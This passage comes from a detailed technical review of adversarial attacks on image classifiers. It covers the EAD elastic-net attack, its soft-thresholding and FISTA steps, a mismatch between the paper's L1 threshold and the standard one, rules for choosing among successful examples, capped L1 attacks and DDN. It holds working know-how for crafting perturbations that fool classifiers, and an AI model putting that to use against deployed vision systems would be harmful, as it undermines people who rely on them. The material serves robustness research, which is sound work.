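| L2 only (β = 0) | (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| elastic net, β = 1 | (−0.16, −0.38) | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| elastic net, β = 3 or more | (0, −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a linear classifier with any number of pixels, the least L1 distortion that changes the label is the score divided by the largest absolute weight. The attacker achieves this by changing only the pixel with that weight, provided it can change enough before reaching black or white. If x₂ starts at 0.3, it can fall by only 0.3, which lowers the score by 1.2. The other 0.8 has to come from x₁, which falls by about 0.27. With many pixels, an attacker minimizing only L1 distortion would push the most influential pixel to black or white, then the next, and so on until the label changes.

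The grouping effect also carries over. If both weights were 4, the changes (−0.5, 0) and (−0.25, −0.25) would have the same L1 distortion, 0.5. The L2 term favours the even split, so pixels with the same influence on the classifier change together.

### Soft-thresholding

The absolute value of a pixel change has a slope of −1 below zero, +1 above zero and no defined slope at zero. Gradient descent tends to jump back and forth across zero. This leaves small changes in pixels that should stay the same, so the perturbation isn't sparse.

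Proximal gradient methods deal with the kink separately. Let x₀ be the original picture and x the current altered one. The attack's objective has a part that gradient descent can handle, g(x) = c · f(x) + ‖x − x₀‖₂², and the L1 part, β‖x − x₀‖₁. At each step, the method replaces g with a simple approximation around x, made of its tangent and a term that penalises moving far away:

g(x) + ∇g(x) · (z − x) + ‖z − x‖₂² / (2α).

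Here z is the next picture and α is the step size. Adding the L1 part, multiplying everything by α and completing the square leaves this problem:

minimise ½‖z − v‖₂² + αβ‖z − x₀‖₁, where v = x − α∇g(x).

The method first takes an ordinary gradient step, which gives the picture v. It then replaces v with a nearby picture that has less L1 distortion. The rule that turns v into this new picture is the proximal operator of the L1 penalty.

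The problem can be solved separately for each pixel value. The attacker keeps the change u that minimises ½(u − d)² + τ|u|, where d is the value's change from the original after the gradient step and τ = αβ is the constant in front of the L1 term.

- For positive u, the slope is u − d + τ, which is zero at u = d − τ. This value is positive only if d is above τ.
- For negative u, the slope is u − d − τ, which is zero at u = d + τ. This value is negative only if d is below −τ.
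- If d is between −τ and τ, neither solution is valid, and the minimum is at the kink, u = 0.

This is soft-thresholding: move every change towards zero by τ, and cancel any change of τ or less.

For example, suppose a pixel has an original value of 0.40 and the threshold is 0.01. If the gradient step moves the pixel to 0.45, soft-thresholding reduces the change from 0.05 to 0.04, and the new value is 0.44. If the gradient step moves it only to 0.405, the change is below the threshold and the pixel goes back to exactly 0.40. A squared penalty with the same constant would divide that 0.005 change by 1.02, leaving about 0.0049, because it shrinks small changes but never removes them.

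The attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by clipping them after thresholding, so it doesn't need the tanh substitution. Clipping works because each small problem is convex, so if its minimum is outside the range, the best allowed value is the nearest end.

### FISTA, line by line

Repeating the gradient step and soft-thresholding gives the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). Chen and colleagues use its faster version, FISTA, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009. It keeps two pictures. One, x, is the candidate adversarial example, and the other, y, is where the algorithm computes the gradient. For a given c, the attack runs as follows:

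1. Set x⁽⁰⁾ and y⁽⁰⁾ to the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of g at y⁽ᵏ⁾ and take a step of size αₖ against it.
3. Soft-threshold the result around the original picture and clip it to the valid range. This gives x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.
4. Set y⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + k/(k + 3) · (x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾).
5. If the classifier gives x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ the target label, count it as a successful example.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until the last step, then choose the final picture from the successful ones by their distortion.

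Line 4 adds momentum by moving y past x by a fraction of the latest change in x. The fraction starts at 0, rises to 1/4, 2/5 and 1/2, and eventually approaches 1. ISTA omits this line and computes the gradient at x.

Suppose the threshold is 0.01, a pixel starts at 0.40, and every gradient step raises it by 0.03. Thresholding then subtracts 0.01 each time. The pixel goes through 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48 without momentum, and through 0.42, 0.44, 0.465 and 0.495 with it. Another pixel, whose gradient step is only 0.008, goes back to its original value every time.

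Line 4 can push y outside the valid range. If a pixel in x rises from 0.98 to 1 and the fraction is 0.7, its value in y is 1.014. This is harmless because the attack uses y only to compute gradients and takes its examples from x.

Each step needs one gradient and a little arithmetic per pixel, so it takes about as much computation as a step of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Chen and colleagues run both attacks with nine values of c and 1,000 steps for each value. Their step size starts at 0.01 and shrinks during the run.

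### The tanh substitution with an L1 penalty

A simpler option would have been to add β‖δ‖₁ to the objective and keep the tanh substitution and the Adam optimiser. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average L1 distortion for random targets. Nearly every attack succeeded, so the averages cover almost the same images.

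| β | MNIST, tanh | MNIST, thresholding | CIFAR-10, tanh | CIFAR-10, thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.46 | 22.63 | 13.62 | 13.39 |
| 0.00001 | 22.66 | 22.60 | 13.43 | 12.24 |
| 0.0001 | 23.11 | 20.98 | 13.64 | 10.40 |
| 0.001 | 22.42 | 17.40 | 13.35 | 8.18 |
| 0.01 | 22.27 | 13.56 | 11.51 | 8.11 |

On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 hardly changed the result with tanh. With thresholding, it reduced L1 distortion by 40% but raised average L2 distortion from 1.95 to 2.40 and L∞ distortion from 0.51 to 0.85. Chen and colleagues conclude that tanh is inadequate for this objective and attribute this to the kink in the L1 penalty, which makes gradient-based optimisers inefficient. Replacing Adam with AdaGrad, RMSProp or plain gradient descent didn't help. An attacker also can't combine tanh with soft-thresholding, because the L1 penalty is no longer a simple absolute value once the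 picture depends on w through tanh.

In the tanh results on CIFAR-10, L1 distortion fell by 15% at β = 0.01, and by similar proportions for the easiest and hardest targets. The paper's description of these results as insensitive to β therefore isn't quite right.

### The threshold and the effective L1 weight

The problem with this comparison is that the threshold in the derivation above is the step size times β, while Chen and colleagues use β itself, both in the algorithm and in the proof in their supplement. With β = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, the standard threshold would be 0.00001, and theirs is 100 times larger.

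The standard form is easy to find in general optimisation software. The library rlaopt, for instance, computes the threshold for its elastic-net penalty by multiplying the L1 weight by the step scaling. (It also puts the L2 penalty into the proximal operator, so it rescales the result after thresholding. EAD leaves the L2 penalty in g.)

Using a larger threshold is the same as using a larger L1 weight. A step size of α and a threshold of β are what the standard method would use for an L1 weight of β/α, because α × (β/α) = β. With the paper's settings, the weight at the start of a run is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The algorithm is therefore minimising something closer to

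c · f(x + δ) + 0.1‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

than to the objective in the paper, where the weight is 0.001.

The L1 penalty dominates the L2 penalty for changes smaller than half the L1 weight. At a weight of 0.001, that means changes below 0.0005, or about an eighth of one level out of 255. At a weight of 0.1, it means changes below 0.05, or about 13 levels. The Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations on CIFAR-10 have a root-mean-square change of about 0.007 per colour value, so an L1 weight of 0.001 would have only a weak effect on a typical change, while a weight of 0.1 would dominate.

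It also means that the two methods in each row of the tanh experiment had different L1 weights. Adam with tanh minimizes the objective as written, so its weight is β, while thresholding starts with a weight 100 times larger. A fairer comparison would pair each tanh result with the thresholding result for a β 100 times smaller.

| L1 weight at the start | MNIST, tanh | MNIST, thresholding | CIFAR-10, tanh | CIFAR-10, thresholding |
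|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22.42 | 22.60 | 13.35 | 12.24 |
| 0.01 | 22.27 | 20.98 | 11.51 | 10.40 |

At a weight of 0.01, thresholding now has an advantage of 6% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, compared with 39% and 30% in the original comparison at β = 0.01. Most of tanh's apparent failure therefore seems to come from a weight that was too small to have much effect. The size of the perturbations also explains why tanh responded on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. The root-mean-square change on MNIST is about 0.07, ten times that on CIFAR-10, so an L1 weight of 0.01 raises the marginal penalty on a typical change by only about 7% on MNIST, compared with about 70% on CIFAR-10.

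Thresholding may be the better method, since it can return pixels to exactly their original values. But the pairs aren't perfectly matched, because the L1 weight in the thresholding runs rises as the step size shrinks. Settling the question would require running the tanh version with β at 0.1 and 1, but the published tests stop at 0.01.

### What the code does

Published implementations of EAD also use the larger threshold, β, so it isn't just a slip in the paper's notation. One is in *Adversarial Survey*, the code that Su, Zhang and colleagues released for a 2018 comparison of 18 ImageNet models. Three of EAD's authors worked on that comparison. Theaversion in Torchattacks also thresholds at β, as does Araujo's (2019) version in the AdverTorch library's *ead.py*.

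All three also reduce the step size in the same way, to α₀√(1 − k/I) after k of I steps. The threshold stays at β, so the effective L1 weight rises during a run and the objective changes with it. With the paper's settings, the weight is 0.1 at the start, 0.14 halfway through, 0.32 after 900 of the 1,000 steps and 1 after 990.

Since the weight depends on the step size, two attacks with the same β can be quite different. The table uses each implementation's default values, except for *Adversarial Survey*, where the step size and number of steps come from an example command in its README.

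| Implementation | β | First step size | Effective L1 weight at the start | Steps for each c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| *Adversarial Survey* | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Torchattacks | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Araujo | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 |

A smaller step size here multiplies the L1 weight by ten, though it may look like a harmless way to make the search more precise. Torchattacks also differs from the paper's algorithm, which starts from the original picture. It sets x and y to that picture only once, before the search over c, so each new value of c continues from where the last run ended.

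The larger threshold also affects the search over c. At the original picture the L2 penalty has no slope, so the first gradient step moves a pixel by α × c × (slope of the logit loss). If this is no more than β for any pixel, thresholding undoes the whole step. The next step is the same except for a smaller α, so the picture never changes. If the steepest slope for any pixel is 1, c has to be above 0.1 to change the picture with the paper's settings, so the runs at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 return the original. With the standard threshold, c would only have to be above 0.001. The README of IBM's *EAD-Attack*, the official code for the paper, suggests fixing c at a large value and skipping the search to save computation. This avoids the wasted runs but usually increases the distortion.

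The published adversarial examples are still valid, since they fool the classifier and have lower L1 distortion. However, the meaning of β needs correcting. A reader who minimises the written objective with β = 0.001 and a standard solver should expect results much closer to those of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### What the proof covers

Chen and colleagues prove that soft-thresholding followed by clipping, with a threshold of β, exactly solves the small problem for each pixel. This is true for any classifier, because the classifier affects the small problem only through its gradient at one point. They present the derivation as a proof that the update is optimal for solving the attack's objective, but it doesn't show that repeating the update leads to the smallest perturbation that works.

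The standard convergence guarantees for ISTA and FISTA require g to be convex, which makes any local minimum a global one. The gradient of g must also change gradually, and the step size must be small enough for that rate of change. After k iterations, the gap to the minimum is then at most proportional to 1/k for ISTA and 1/k² for FISTA. In EAD, g contains a neural network, so it isn't convex. The logit loss also has kinks, for example where the lead reaches κ or a different class becomes the runner-up. FISTA's faster rate is therefore a reason to try it here, but doesn't guarantee better results.

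The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the attack does miss better solutions when β is large. If it always found the successful picture with the lowest penalty, raising β should never increase L1 distortion, because a larger β penalizes that distortion more heavily. Between β = 0.001 and β = 0.05, average L1 distortion fell only slightly for random targets, from 8.2 to 7.7, and rose from 12.1 to 14.7 for the hardest targets. Chen and colleagues attribute such increases to excessive shrinking and thresholding. At β = 0.05, each step moves every altered value about 13 levels back towards the original, so only pixels with a very steep gradient can change, and the attack needs a much larger c to move them.

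## Which successful perturbation is kept, and where does it change the image?

EAD's nine runs of 1,000 steps produce 9,000 altered images for every original. Runs with a small c may contain no successes, but later runs can contain hundreds, and the attack has to return one of these successes. The Carlini–Wagner attack returns the one with the least L2 distortion, whereas EAD needs a rule for weighing L1 against L2 distortion.

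Chen and colleagues try two rules for selecting among the successful pictures. The EN rule keeps the one with the lowest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², which is the penalty part of the attack's objective. The L1 rule keeps the one with the lowest ‖δ‖₁, regardless of L2 distortion. Neither rule affects the optimiser, since both are applied only to pictures it has already produced.

Suppose a run with β = 0.001 produces two successful pictures. Picture A has an L1 distortion of 17.4 and an L2 distortion of 2.0, and B has 14.1 and 2.2. The EN rule gives A a score of 0.0174 + 4.00 = 4.02 and B a score of 0.0141 + 4.84 = 4.85, so it keeps A, while the L1 rule keeps B. The EN rule would keep B only if β were above about 0.25.

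### Why the EN rule mostly measures L2 distortion

These numbers are close to the real averages on MNIST. At β = 0.001, the L1 term makes up less than 1% of the EN score on MNIST and about 3% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the EN rule chooses almost the same image as a rule that uses only L2 distortion.

The optimiser gives L1 distortion much more weight because its larger threshold makes the effective L1 weight 0.1 or more. So EAD searches for perturbations with low L1 distortion and then, under the EN rule, keeps roughly the one with the lowest L2 distortion. This probably explains why switching to the L1 rule makes such a large difference even though the search stays the same.

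### How the result depends on β

Chen and colleagues tested both rules with eight values of β on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average L1, L2 and L∞ distortion, in that order, for random targets. At least 99.9% of the attacks succeeded in every case.

| β | MNIST, EN rule | MNIST, L1 rule | CIFAR-10, EN rule | CIFAR-10, L1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20.98 / 1.95 / 0.52 | 18.69 / 1.98 / 0.57 | 10.40 / 0.41 / 0.06 | 7.70 / 0.47 / 0.09 |
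| 0.001 | 17.40 / 2.00 / 0.59 | 14.11 / 2.21 / 0.77 | 8.18 / 0.50 / 0.10 | 6.13 / 0.62 / 0.17 |
| 0.005 | 14.49 / 2.26 / 0.77 | 11.99 / 2.49 / 0.93 | 8.46 / 0.62 / 0.15 | 5.15 / 0.89 / 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 / 2.40 / 0.85 | 11.69 / 2.68 / 0.97 | 8.11 / 0.74 / 0.21 | 5.28 / 0.96 / 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 13.38 / 2.71 / 0.92 | 11.59 / 2.87 / 0.99 | 7.74 / 1.08 / 0.43 | 6.57 / 1.23 / 0.57 |

At any given β, the L1 rule produces less L1 distortion and more L2 and L∞ distortion than the EN rule. Raising β has a similar effect, up to a point. On MNIST, the L1 rule at β = 0.001 gives nearly the same average L1, L2 and L∞ distortions as the EN rule at β = 0.005.

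A larger β eventually stops helping. On MNIST, the L1 distortion barely falls beyond β = 0.01, while the L2 distortion keeps rising. By β = 0.05, the average L∞ distortion under the L1 rule is 0.99, so nearly every example has at least one pixel that went from black to white or the reverse. On CIFAR-10, the L1 rule does best at β = 0.005. At β = 0.05, its L1, L2 and L∞ distortions are all higher, and for the hardest targets the L1 distortion is 60% higher (12.81 against 7.98).

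On CIFAR-10, switching to the L1 rule is better than continuing to raise β. The L1 rule at β = 0.0001 and the EN rule at β = 0.05 reach almost the same L1 distortion, 7.70 and 7.74, but the EN rule's examples have more than twice the L2 distortion and nearly five times the L∞ distortion.

Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001 for their other experiments because it reduces L1 distortion considerably while keeping the L2 and L∞ distortions "comparable" to those at β = 0. "Comparable" is a fair description of the EN rule's results on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the EN rule at this β raises L2 distortion by 28% and more than doubles L∞ distortion. The L1 rule raises both further on CIFAR-10.

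Later studies don't always use the same settings. The CleverHans library (Papernot and colleagues) lets the user choose either rule. *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) uses both rules with β = 0.1 to test a detector. That β is 100 times Chen and colleagues' usual value and twice the largest in their sweep. A result for "EAD" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing β and the rule.

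### Distortion on three datasets

The next table compares EAD at β = 0.001 with the Carlini–Wagner attack and the iterated fast gradient method (I-FGM), again for random targets. Each cell gives the average L1, L2 and L∞ distortion of the successful examples.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 22.46 / 1.972 / 0.514 | 13.62 / 0.392 / 0.044 | 232.2 / 0.705 / 0.03 |
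| EAD, EN rule | 17.40 / 2.001 / 0.594 | 8.18 / 0.502 / 0.097 | 69.47 / 1.563 / 0.238 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 14.11 / 2.211 / 0.768 | 6.07 / 0.613 / 0.170 | 40.9 / 1.598 / 0.293 |
| I-FGM, L1 version | 32.94 / 2.606 / 0.591 | 17.53 / 0.502 / 0.055 | 526.4 / 1.609 / 0.054 |
| I-FGM, L2 version | 30.32 / 2.410 / 0.561 | 17.12 / 0.489 / 0.054 | 774.1 / 2.358 / 0.086 |
| I-FGM, L∞ version | 71.39 / 3.472 / 0.227 | 33.30 / 0.680 / 0.018 | 864.2 / 2.079 / 0.01 |

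(The L1 rule's figure for CIFAR-10 differs slightly from the one in the β table, 6.13, presumably because it comes from a separate run.)

The trade-off between norms is largest on ImageNet. Compared with the Carlini–Wagner attack, EAD with the L1 rule reduces L1 distortion by 82%, but it more than doubles L2 distortion and multiplies L∞ distortion by almost ten. The largest change to a pixel value, averaged over images, rises from about 8 levels out of 255 to about 75. Chen and colleagues describe their ImageNet examples as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they base this on looking at pictures, not on tests with viewers.

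On ImageNet, switching from the EN rule to the L1 rule lowers L1 distortion by 41% and raises L2 distortion by only 2%. On CIFAR-10, the same switch lowers L1 distortion by 26% but raises L2 distortion by 22%.

The difference in L1 distortion between the Carlini–Wagner attack and EAD also depends on the target class. Chen and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet pictures, using nine random wrong classes as targets for each. The Carlini–Wagner attack had 7.1 times the L1 distortion of EAD with the L1 rule for the easiest of the nine targets (157.3 against 22.1), but only 3.3 times for the hardest (330.3 against 100).

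Chen and colleagues also stress that EAD has less L1 distortion than the L1 version of I-FGM, by 47% on MNIST, 53% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on ImageNet under the EN rule. This comparison is weak because the L1 version of I-FGM uses the L1 norm only to set the length of each step, and nothing in the method favors leaving pixels unchanged. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it produced slightly more L1 distortion than the L2 version did. It was given plenty of computation, with 10,000 gradients per picture for the search over budgets, compared with 9,000 for EAD. On ImageNet, it succeeded in only 77% of cases, so its average probably leaves out the hardest ones and the true gap may be larger.

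Chen and colleagues conclude that L2 and L∞ distortion aren't enough to evaluate a network's robustness, because EAD still succeeds every time with large values of both. The success rate alone is weak evidence for this, since nothing limits the size of EAD's perturbations. A better argument is that tests with small L2 or L∞ limits would miss these examples. For instance, a test with an L∞ limit of 8/255 excludes an image with a pixel value changed by 75 levels, even if the attack altered very few pixels.

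### The effective number of changed values

The ratio of squared L1 distortion to squared L2 distortion, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², estimates how many colour values a perturbation δ changes. If the perturbation changes k values by the same amount a, its L1 distortion is ka and its squared L2 distortion is ka², so the ratio is k²a²/ka² = k. If the changes are unequal, the ratio is lower than the number of changed values, because small changes count for less.

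For the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet, the averages give 232.2²/0.705², or about 108,000 of the 268,203 values in an image. For EAD with the L1 rule, they give 40.9²/1.598², or about 655 values. The table shows the same calculation for all three datasets.

| Attack | MNIST (784 values) | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet (268,203 values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 130 | 1,207 | 108,000 |
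| EAD, EN rule | 76 | 266 | 1,980 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 41 | 98 | 655 |

These figures are only rough because a ratio of averages isn't the same as an average of ratios. For example, if one perturbation has L1 and L2 distortions of 10 and 1, and another has 90 and 3, their effective numbers are 100 and 900. Those average 500, but the average distortions of 50 and 2 give 625. An error of this size wouldn't matter much here, since the two attacks differ by a factor of about 165 on ImageNet.

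The effective number is also quite different from a count of the altered values. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, found that the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet altered 263,140 values on average, or 98% of the picture. Their average distortions give an effective number of about 85,000, so most of those alterations are very small. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues report a count for EAD.

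Small changes can still matter to an attack's success. Xu and colleagues compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with their own StrAttack, which divides the image into blocks and penalises the L2 norm of the change in each block, so that whole blocks stay unchanged. When they removed the smallest changes from the Carlini–Wagner examples to leave as many altered values as in StrAttack's, only 6.7% of the examples still worked. StrAttack itself succeeded every time for random targets on ImageNet, altering 52,328 values on average. It had less L1 distortion than the Carlini–Wagner attack (152 against 198) but more L2 distortion (1.06 against 0.68), the same trade-off as in EAD. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends this approach with an attack that controls both the number of altered pixels or groups and the size of the largest change. That attack also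 succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Where the changes fall

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the L1 penalty as removing unnecessary changes to insignificant pixels and shrinking the changes to important ones. A pixel is "insignificant" if changing it has little effect on the attack's loss, which depends on both the image and the target class.

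Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, tested whether attacks put their largest changes where the classifier is most sensitive. They divided each ImageNet picture into blocks of 13 by 13 pixels and measured each block's sensitivity as the rise in the correct class's logit plus the fall in the target's logit when the block's original pixels were restored. Across 5,000 adversarial examples, sensitivity correlated more strongly with the size of the change for the Carlini–Wagner attack, EAD and StrAttack than for I-FGSM, which changes every pixel.

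Part of this correlation comes from the method itself, because undoing a large change usually affects the logits more than undoing a small one, wherever in the image it is. I-FGSM also spreads its changes fairly evenly, which leaves little variation in their size to correlate with anything.

A second test avoids this problem by using class activation maps, which show how much each area of an image contributes to a class's score. Xu and colleagues took the top 30% of the map for the correct class in the original image and divided the L2 norm of the perturbation inside that area by the L2 norm of the whole perturbation. StrAttack scored highest and I-FGSM lowest, with the Carlini–Wagner attack and EAD in between. A perturbation spread evenly over the image would score √0.3, or about 0.55. In the 2018 paper, a similar test on 500 ImageNet examples gave 0.65 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and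 0.77 for StrAttack. The perturbations are therefore stronger in the areas that matter for the correct class, but a good part of them lies elsewhere.

A targeted attack can benefit from changing areas outside the one that matters for the correct class, because it has to raise the target's score as well as lower the correct one. When Xu and colleagues altered a "flatworm" image so that it was classified as a "knot", restricting changes to the area that mattered for "flatworm" raised the largest L2 distortion in any block from 0.25 to 1.2.

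### Do L1 attacks need concentrated changes?

EAD's low effective numbers might suggest that an attack has to make a few large changes to keep L1 distortion low. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested this by capping the change to each colour value. The perturbations had to satisfy ‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, where B is the total budget and c is the cap, not the loss weight. The paper tried caps of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 levels out of 255, as well as no cap.

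The untargeted attacks were APGD-L1 and SLIDE, which have a fixed budget, and FMN-L1, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. After each step, the capped versions move the perturbation to the nearest one that satisfies both limits. They do this by soft-thresholding, as in EAD, and then clipping, with the threshold set so that the total stays within the budget.

Shirian and colleagues ran each attack on six networks without adversarial training, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. This gave 18 settings. The main budgets were 4 for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet. For each setting, they picked the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

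In all 18 settings, a cap of 32/255 or less was enough to keep at least 95% of the attacks' success, which was the requirement for choosing a cap. The median chosen cap was 8/255, but it rose to 32/255 under a stricter requirement of 99%. With the caps chosen at 95%, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, the largest change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. The 97% partly reflects the 95% requirement, so the size of the caps is more informative.

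APGD-L1 fooled ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, on 89.0% of the images without a cap on the change to each value, and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. Under this cap, an attack has to change at least 20 × 255/4 = 1,275 values to use the whole L1 budget of 20. The cap therefore accounts for some of the increase in the effective number of changed values, but it didn't guarantee that the attack would still succeed.

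A capped attack might look more spread out just because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each picture with a budget equal to the L1 distortion of the successful capped example. The table gives the medians for APGD-L1.

| Dataset and cap | Largest change, uncapped | Largest change, capped | Effective number, uncapped | Effective number, capped |
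|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.306 | 0.063 | 37 | 90 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 0.457 | 0.016 | 215 | 1,770 |

The uncapped attack succeeded on 99% of these CIFAR-10 pictures and 97% of the ImageNet ones. So for most pictures, a perturbation can succeed at the same L1 distortion either by changing a few values a lot, as the uncapped attacks do, or by spreading the change more evenly.

The capped examples on ResNet-50 were also closer to the originals on the perceptual measure LPIPS. The median distance fell by 68% for APGD-L1, 38% for FMN-L1 and 26% for SLIDE. Shirian and colleagues didn't test whether people find the capped changes harder to see.

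### Clipping afterwards and weak baselines

The attack has to take the cap into account while it runs. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, Shirian and colleagues compared capped attacks with uncapped ones whose perturbations they clipped to 16/255 at the end. APGD-L1 succeeded on 92.2% of the images when it used the cap throughout and on 46.7% when its perturbations were clipped afterwards. For FMN-L1, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%.

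Clipping reduces the largest changes without increasing others to compensate. It probably affects FMN-L1 more because that attack minimizes the size of the successful perturbation, which leaves its examples so close to the decision boundary that even a small reduction can make them fail. This may also explain why so few Carlini–Wagner examples remained adversarial after Xu and colleagues removed the smallest changes from them.

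The uncapped attacks sometimes missed successful perturbations. Against ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of the pictures without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so a perfect uncapped attack would do at least as well. The cap selected for this network, 4/255, gave 67.3%, which is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate the same attack reached. The requirement to keep 95% of the uncapped success rate is therefore easier to meet when the uncapped attack is weak.

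This doesn't seem to explain the overall result. On CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues gave APGD-L1 five random starts instead of one and FMN-L1 500 steps instead of 100. Both attacks improved with and without the cap, and the capped versions still succeeded about 96% as often as the uncapped ones. SLIDE's results are harder to interpret because its capped and uncapped versions enforce the budget differently.

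### Mixed results on adversarially trained networks

Shirian and colleagues also ran APGD-L1 and SLIDE on four adversarially trained networks, where the median cap rose to 64/255. APGD-L1 kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255 against a CIFAR-10 network trained on L1 attacks, though even without a cap it fooled that network on fewer than 9% of the pictures. Both attacks needed a cap of 64/255 against a network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together.

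Two networks trained only on L∞ attacks gave the least consistent results. APGD-L1 couldn't keep 95% of its success under any of the caps, on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but SLIDE could with a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and just 4/255 on ImageNet. Training on small changes to every pixel may protect a network against the kind of perturbation that a cap requires, but this can't be the full explanation, because SLIDE succeeded.

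The study didn't include EAD, and it didn't test any of the examples on a second network. Adding a cap to EAD would be simple, since its clipping step could use a narrower range around each original value. The study doesn't show whether EAD would keep its low L1 distortion under such a cap, or whether more evenly spread examples would transfer better or worse.

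## Do newer algorithms find smaller L1 and L2 perturbations?

The Carlini–Wagner attack and EAD need a lot of computation because they start again for every value of c they try. They compute 9,000 gradients per picture with Chen and colleagues' settings and up to 90,000 with Carlini's code. Fixing c in advance is a poor alternative because the best value varies widely between pictures. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, the best c for MNIST pictures ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), and adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than ordinary ones.

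Newer attacks avoid the search. Some replace the penalty with a limit on perturbation size, which DDN and FMN adjust as they go. Others, such as ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD, keep a weight like c but change it during the run. For L2, the best of these attacks roughly match the full Carlini–Wagner attack on ordinary networks with a small fraction of the computation, and find smaller perturbations on some defended ones. For L1, the best of them do clearly better than EAD. All the comparisons below test each example only on the classifier it was built on, so they don't measure transfer.

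### DDN: direction and length

DDN stands for "decoupled direction and norm". It keeps the perturbation at a chosen L2 length, the radius ε, and changes the radius depending on whether the last picture fooled the classifier. Each step of an untargeted attack goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss and move the perturbation a distance α along it: δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖₂.
2. If the last picture fooled the classifier, reduce ε by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
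3. Rescale the perturbation to the new radius, x ← x₀ + ε · δ/‖δ‖₂, and clip the pixel values to the valid range.

The radius starts at 1, and α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run. The attack returns the successful picture with the lowest L2 distortion. There is no c because the attack never adds the loss to the distortion. The loss affects only the direction, and the label determines the length. Dividing by ‖g‖₂ also lets DDN use cross-entropy, even though the gradient may be tiny at the start and much larger near the boundary.

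In the earlier example of a two-pixel linear classifier, the attacker has to lower 3x₁ + 4x₂ by 2, and the smallest L2 distortion that works is 0.4. The direction is right from the first step, so only the radius has to change. It rises to 1.05 because the original picture doesn't fool the classifier, then shrinks by 5% a step. After 19 reductions it is 0.396, which is slightly too small. From then on, failures and successes alternate, and the successful distances fall from 0.417 to 0.416 to 0.415. An increase followed by a reduction multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so near the boundary each successful distance is only 0.25% smaller than the last.

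The table compares DDN with the compute-heavy version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps for each. Runs could stop early, so the average number of gradients is below 90,000. The attacks are untargeted, and the times are for 1,000 images on one graphics card.

| Dataset | Attack | Mean L2 distortion | Gradients per picture | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
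| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 1.396 | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 | 100 | 1.5 seconds |
| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 | 1,000 | 15 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.154 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 0.150 | 100 | 5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.148 | 1,000 | 48 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 0.469 | 21,309 | 35 hours |
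| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 0.383 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.362 | 1,000 | 99 minutes |

The Carlini–Wagner attack still finds slightly smaller perturbations than DDN on MNIST and in the targeted tests on CIFAR-10. In those CIFAR-10 tests, its perturbations are about 2% smaller on average over all wrong classes and 4% smaller for the hardest one. DDN's main advantage in these tests is its speed.

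Its 23% lead on ImageNet may be overstated. Carlini and Wagner reported an average of 0.32 for untargeted examples on the same type of network, which is lower than either attack's figure here. They used different images, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but early stopping or the ported code may have made their attack perform worse in the later test.

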